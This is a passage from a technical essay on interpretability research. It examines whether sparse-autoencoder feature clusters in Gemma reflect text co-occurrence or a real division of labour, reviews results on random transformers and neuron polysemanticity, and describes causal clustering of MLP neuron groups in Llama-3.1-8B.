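A second thought experiment in Apollo Research's post supports the view that feature clusters come from the text. Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences is exactly how much they differ in meaning. Sentences about blue boats lie near sentences about other blue things and other boats. The space has clusters because the sentences do, and listing them wouldn't explain how the space works. If training an SAE resembles clustering, its features could also come from clusters in the text.

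Both readings can be partly true. Learning which subjects occur together helps a model predict text, and the model could then process those subjects separately. The lobes matter for interpretability only if we can learn something about the model from them that we couldn't learn from the text.

So far, patterns in the text seem to explain the clusters better than a division of jobs within the model does. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder only copies its input, so it has no separate jobs to divide, but its science words still cluster. The months also form a circle in word embeddings, which do no reasoning about them.

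The arrangement of features can also come from a model's task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another. They used 1,000 cities and showed each pair only once, so no cities were correlated in the data, but the network still learned a map. Accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 per cent when they removed everything from the city vectors except the directions that encode coordinates, and fell to 22 per cent when they removed those directions instead. A similar result for lobes would be features that lie close together even though neither they nor the features they usually fire with occur in the same texts.

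The link between firing and direction is weaker at Gemma's layer 0, which is harder to interpret but suggests that the model's processing strengthens the link. Karkada and colleagues found something similar: the representations of the months formed a clearer circle in later layers when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. This may be only because later layers contain more information about what the text is about.

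### SAEs on random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so any structure in its features must come from the text or the network's design. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used that explanation to judge where the feature fired.

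In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones, though the gap between them was wider in the smallest models. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell to near chance, so the explanations did not get high scores regardless of the input.

The features of the random models were simpler. They mostly fired on one token or a few, even in later layers, where the features of trained models fired on a wider range of tokens. One possible reason is that random layers pass on structure already in the input. If the input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few components in new directions, and an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues conclude only that these scores fail to show that SAEs learn more from trained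 models, not that SAEs learn nothing more from them.

Other studies find larger differences between trained and random models:

- Gerasimov and colleagues got high explanation scores even from the random GPT-2 whose features were rarely stable across seeds.
- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small sets of a model's raw dimensions, without SAEs. In random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the required score. The paper attributes the weak signal that remained to similarities between the input embeddings.
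- Bricken and colleagues found many single-token features in a random one-layer transformer. Some other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code or LaTeX.

The code and LaTeX features are a reason for caution about the lobe study, because a random model seems able to separate some of the same kinds of text. Features for single tokens could also form a lobe just because their tokens appear in the same texts.

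Features that fire together are less likely to have similar directions in a model with random weights, because random token vectors are nearly perpendicular. But attention still mixes earlier tokens into each activation, so all the activations in a mathematics paper could share a component. Features that fire mainly on such papers might include that component in their directions. A Gemma model with random weights might therefore have clear lobes by co-occurrence that only weakly match the features' directions. Nobody appears to have tested this.

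*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the model, comparing ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only 3 to 8 per cent worse at detecting a concept from five features. An SAE with random decoder directions can't have spatial modularity, so good scores on such tests are no evidence that an SAE has found a meaningful arrangement of features.

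### Controls that would separate the readings

Three controls would help to show where the lobes come from:

| Control | If the same lobes appear | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly initialised Gemma | The lobes need no learning | Training matters, but perhaps only by teaching the model which words go together |
| Word counts alone | The lobes may add nothing to vocabulary | The features capture something that vocabulary doesn't |
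| Subjects mixed within blocks | Something other than the block's subject links the features | Either reading could be right |

Researchers could train one SAE on a copy of Gemma with every weight randomised and another on a copy randomised except for its trained token embeddings. If only the second SAE had lobes that matched its decoder directions, the match would probably come from the embeddings. Finding no lobes in either copy wouldn't prove that Gemma divides its work, because word embeddings also need training, and they learn which words occur together.

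The control with word counts takes less computation and is more informative. Researchers could record which of the 16,000 most common words appear in each of the same 200,000 blocks and run the same clustering with the phi coefficient. They could then assign new blocks to the most active word lobe and to the most active feature lobe, and compare the two assignments. If they nearly always agree, a table of words would have been enough to find the lobes. Researchers could test the link between firing together and direction in the same way, using word embeddings trained on counts alone in place of decoder directions. If word lobes matched these embeddings as well as Gemma's lobes match its decoder directions, the match would not be special to Gemma.

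One could control for subject matter by building each block from four 64-token passages, one each of code, mathematics, scientific prose and dialogue. Differences in subject between blocks could then no longer explain why some features fire in the same blocks and others don't. It would be best to record which features fire on whole documents and then mix the records, because sudden changes of subject could alter the activations. Any lobes that remained would be hard to explain by subject matter. If the lobes disappeared, that would be only weak evidence against functional lobes, since features that do separate jobs for code and dialogue would also fire together in every block.

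The most direct test would be to train a new language model on text mixed in this way. If code and mathematics require their own machinery, the model's features for them should still lie close together when measured on ordinary documents. If the lobes come from subjects that share a context during training, they should become weaker. A small model might be enough for a first attempt. The passages would have to be short, because the words within each one would still share a subject.

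## Clusters of neurons and the renewed case for studying them

Researchers cluster SAE features instead of neurons largely because they believe that individual neurons respond to too many unrelated things. In late 2026 several groups challenged this belief with new measurements. If they are right, researchers could look for clusters among neurons directly, without training an SAE or dealing with the feature splitting and absorption it introduces.

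### How much do neurons mix?

The most optimistic estimate comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an informal essay by a researcher at Goodfire. It reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet account for the other 2 to 4 per cent. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in many current models multiply two signals together, so they can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Counting the signs separately makes neurons look somewhat cleaner, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated meaning when negative counts as two clean poles. It would still be a mixed unit in a graph of whole neurons.

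Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on what you count as one thing and on how weak an activation you include. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines.

The kind of mixing matters more for clusters than the amount. If superposition causes the mixing, a network should combine features that rarely occur together, because those interfere least. A neuron might then respond to both source code and parliamentary debates, and a graph of neurons would lose the boundary between them, as in the constructed example where four neurons hide two perfect clusters. Cammarata thinks most of the mixing comes instead from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to new cases that resemble its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't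 contain "iy". Since "diy" and "do it yourself" appear in similar text, a neuron that fires on both would probably still be placed in the right cluster.

Part of Cammarata's evidence against superposition comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early test case for the field, were easy to interpret. Later improvements in architecture raised that share to 99 to 100 per cent, with no change in size or training data. This suggests that some famous polysemantic neurons resulted from a flawed design, though it doesn't show the same for language models.

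The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to distinguish text on which a neuron fires from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a rough description rules most of it out. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73 per cent of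 the damage from switching the neuron off, where 100 per cent is the most the method could undo. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs can still add a single concept. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels.

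A co-occurrence graph uses only the inputs, so the "John" neuron would link two unrelated subjects. The 1 per cent figure doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only concepts added at the same moment. A neuron could still link unrelated subjects in the graph by adding one concept in a computing manual and another in a sermon, even if it never added both at once.

### Many neurons are active at a time

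Clusters could also be hard to find if neurons fire too often. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They take this as evidence that neurons are sparse.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that the test did not cover a shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. When all of these neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough. The reply also measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of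 neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

All these shares are far above the 0.25 per cent of features active on an average token in the dictionary that gave the lobes. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If a neuron counted as firing only above the 97th percentile, and its firings were independent, it would still fire at least once in 99.96 per cent of the lobe method's 256-token blocks. Real neurons fire in bursts, so the true figure is lower, but it's probably still high enough to make clusters hard to detect. Someone who applied the method to neurons unchanged could find no lobes because the blocks were too long for units that fire this often, and wrongly conclude that polysemantic neurons were the cause.

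### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features on the same task in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top ones as a circuit, and set the rest to their average activations. They scored the circuit C by its faithfulness:

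$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the ratio close to 0.

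Two changes to the usual procedure made neurons competitive with SAE features. The first was to use the true neurons instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, which earlier comparisons had treated as neurons. Those coordinates are weighted sums of the true neurons, and their axes are no more special than those of the residual stream. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but SAE features still had a slight advantage. The advantage disappeared when Arora and colleagues made the second change, switching to RelP, a method that estimates each unit's effect by treating the model's nonlinear operations as linear for the given input. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores.

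So some of the evidence against studying neurons came from testing the wrong values. The comparison covers one grammatical task with fixed sentence templates, though Arora and colleagues also report supporting results on two Gemma 2 models. They also traced how a model answers a two-step question, from a city to its state and from the state to its capital, and found small sets of neurons for the separate steps.

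### Clustering neurons by their effects

Shilov, Fel and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, came closest to doing for neurons what Li and colleagues did for SAE features. They built a co-occurrence graph and searched it for clusters. They used Llama-3.1-8B and ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical web pages, plus about half a million chosen to cover behaviours such as answering quiz questions and writing code.

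The graph does not record which neurons fire together. Shilov and colleagues instead asked which neurons matter together for the next token. At the last position of each prompt, they scored neuron j in layer ℓ by

$$a_{\ell j} = \left| h_{\ell j}\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_{\ell j}} \right|$$

where h is the neuron's activation and p(ŷ) is the probability of the token that the model considers most likely. The derivative measures how sensitive that probability is to the neuron. Multiplying it by h gives a rough estimate of how much the log probability would change if the neuron went to zero. They kept the five neurons with the highest scores in each of the first 30 layers. That makes 150 neurons per prompt and about 11,000 pairs, against some 30 million pairs in a block of the lobe study if every feature fired at the average rate.

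The weight of an edge is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count of prompts two neurons share exceeds the count expected from their separate frequencies. Suppose two neurons are each in the top five on 20,000 of ten million prompts. By chance they would share about 40, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. If they share 2,000, the z-score is about 310. Shilov and colleagues kept edges with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts.

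This weight is less different from the one used for lobes than it looks. For units that are rarely active, the z-score is approximately the phi coefficient times the square root of the number of prompts N:

$$z \approx \phi \sqrt{N}$$

In the example, phi is about 0.098 and √N is about 3,160, so their product is again about 310. The two studies therefore weight pairs of units in nearly the same way. They differ more in when they count a unit as on.

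To find clusters, Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, which here looks for the grouping with the highest value of

$$H = \sum_c \left( w_c - \gamma\, \frac{n_c (n_c - 1)}{2} \right)$$

where w_c is the total edge weight inside cluster c, as in the modularity score, and n_c is the number of neurons in it. Every pair inside a cluster costs γ, so merging two clusters raises H only if the average weight between their members is above γ. The algorithm begins with each neuron in a cluster of its own and moves neurons to neighbouring clusters while this raises H. It then breaks each cluster into well-connected pieces, treats every piece as a single node, and repeats.

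Spectral clustering requires choosing the number of clusters in advance, whereas Leiden requires only a resolution parameter, γ. Higher values of γ give smaller, tighter clusters. Shilov and colleagues pooled the results for six values of γ from 32 to 1,024, which correspond to average phi coefficients of roughly 0.01 to 0.3. They discarded clusters with more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 neurons that were in the top five on more than a fifth of prompts.

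### Testing the groups

Unlike the lobes, these groups had to pass causal tests. Shilov and colleagues took new prompts and changed activations at the last token, in some or all of the layers that a group spans. They compared the model's predictions before and after with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A group explains a prompt if it meets three conditions in the same set of layers:

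1. Switching off the group changes the predictions, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
2. Switching off all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, leaves the predictions nearly the same, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
3. Switching off the group and those other neurons together changes the predictions by at least 0.7.

Without the third condition, a group could pass the second simply because the model didn't need the MLPs in those layers for that prompt.

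The clearest example is a group of six neurons in six layers that promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's first choice is "essential", but with the group switched off it is "crucial". On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in the article "an", switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Switching off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, except four that are always on, gave only 0.053.

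The six neurons partly duplicate one another. With the other neurons in their layers off, removing any one of the six had almost no effect, but removing all of them raised the average divergence from 0.06 to 4.56. Testing the neurons one at a time would therefore have made all six seem unimportant. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

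Across all held-out prompts, 10.3 per cent had a group that explained the contribution of at least one layer, 8.7 per cent had one that did so for at least four layers, and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. This is a loose sense of "explained", because the attention layers and all the other MLP layers keep working normally. In a separate, smaller run, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, preserving the groups' sizes and the neurons' frequencies. The shuffled groups explained 2.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real groups in that run. With thousands of groups and many sets of layers, some pass by chance, so the real groups' lead of about seven percentage points is the better measure of what the clustering found.

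In the same run, Shilov and colleagues also tested a variation that bears directly on the lobes. They chose each layer's top five neurons by activation size alone, rather than by estimated effect, and then built the groups as before. These groups explained only 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups. The figure was 2.5 per cent when they measured each activation against the neuron's usual range.

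This result counts against the premise that units which fire together work together, at least for neurons on a single token. It also fits the mismatch Lange and colleagues found between input-based and effect-based groups in tiny digit classifiers. The comparison with the shuffled groups is somewhat harsh, because those groups still consisted of neurons already selected for their influence, and random groups of strongly active neurons might have done worse. SAE features might also fit the premise better than neurons do, but this run didn't test that.

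### What the neuron groups do

Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 groups found at γ = 256, each of which explained at least ten held-out prompts. The last column gives the share of prompts, counting only those that at least one classified group explained.

| Type of group | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
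| Holding down a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

They caution that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Still, few of the groups resemble lobes. Those classed as topics promote vocabulary from a narrow field, such as football or abstract algebra, and explain very few prompts. Most of the others influence a choice between particular words in almost any kind of text.

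The method favours groups of this sort because it looks only at the last token and the model's single most likely prediction. A group that made a thousand mathematical words slightly more likely in every sentence of a paper would seldom reach the top five or shift one prediction enough to pass. The rarity of topic groups is therefore weak evidence against lobes.

Several of the groups do jobs you would expect in a lobe for code and mathematics. One completes LaTeX commands, another closes HTML tags, and an eight-neuron group adds numbers. Without a group of 42 neurons, the model completes "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. These groups could all belong to one larger cluster, but the limit of 128 neurons would have excluded it.

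### Neuron groups compared with lobes

The two studies differ in nearly every choice a researcher has to make:

| | Lobes (Li and colleagues) | Neuron groups (Shilov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2b | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Unit | SAE feature at one layer | MLP neuron in any of 30 layers |
| When a unit counts as on | Strength above 1 | Among the five most influential in its layer |
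| Window | 256 tokens | One token |
| Edge weight | Phi coefficient | Z-score |
| Clustering | Spectral, with every feature in a lobe | Leiden, keeping groups of at most 128 |
| Typical size | Thousands | Often fewer than ten |
| Test | Match with decoder directions | Switching neurons off |

These results do not show that neurons form small working groups while SAE features form large topical ones. The long window would by itself make the lobes more topical, and choosing neurons by their effect would by itself tilt the neuron groups towards particular predictions.

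To learn what the basis contributes, one would have to apply the same modularity measure to neurons and SAE features from the same model. Arora and colleagues compare the two on one model, but only by circuit size, which doesn't show whether different tasks use the same neurons. If agreement and arithmetic each need a circuit of 200 neurons, for example, the circuits could share 150 neurons or none, and the tasks would be separate only if they shared none.

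A fair comparison could use the MLP neurons at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and the Gemma Scope dictionary for the MLP output at the same layer. Researchers would set the thresholds so that a similar share of units fires in each window, and try several window lengths. They could then compute Q for both graphs and subtract the value each reaches after random rewiring, since a graph's size and density also affect the best Q. Repeating the comparison with links based on effects would show whether the basis or the type of link matters more.

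A higher score for SAE features could mean that the dictionary separated clusters that the neurons mix together, or that it created the clusters, as in the constructed case where an SAE splits "therefore" into a mathematics version and a prose version. Neurons are part of the model, so an SAE can't have produced their clusters. If the neuron clusters and feature clusters grouped texts the same way, it would be much harder to dismiss the lobes as a product of the dictionary.

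### The case for keeping SAEs

Small groups of neurons leave nearly 90 per cent of prompts unexplained. Shilov and colleagues say the explained share could be higher, because their method can miss groups that rarely appear in the data, work across several tokens or share neurons with other groups. But it's also possible that most of a model's computation can't be described in terms of a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts.

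Practical results are also mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models about as well with single neurons as with trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A more basic obstacle is that the residual stream has no neurons. At layer 12, where Li and colleagues found the lobes, it is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention layers and MLPs. A neuron-based study would have to collect neurons from all the earlier layers, and it would still miss what attention contributed. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, researchers would need another way to find directions in the residual stream.

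In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model working near its full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, clean MLP neurons are no argument against using SAEs on the residual stream, where Li and colleagues used one.

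Researchers could also study neurons and features together. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and researchers could compare these vectors with the decoder directions of the features in a lobe. If largely separate sets of neurons wrote to the code features and the dialogue features, and switching off one set mainly affected its own lobe, that would be evidence of a division of labour in the model. If the same neurons wrote to both, the lobes would more likely reflect the subjects of the texts.
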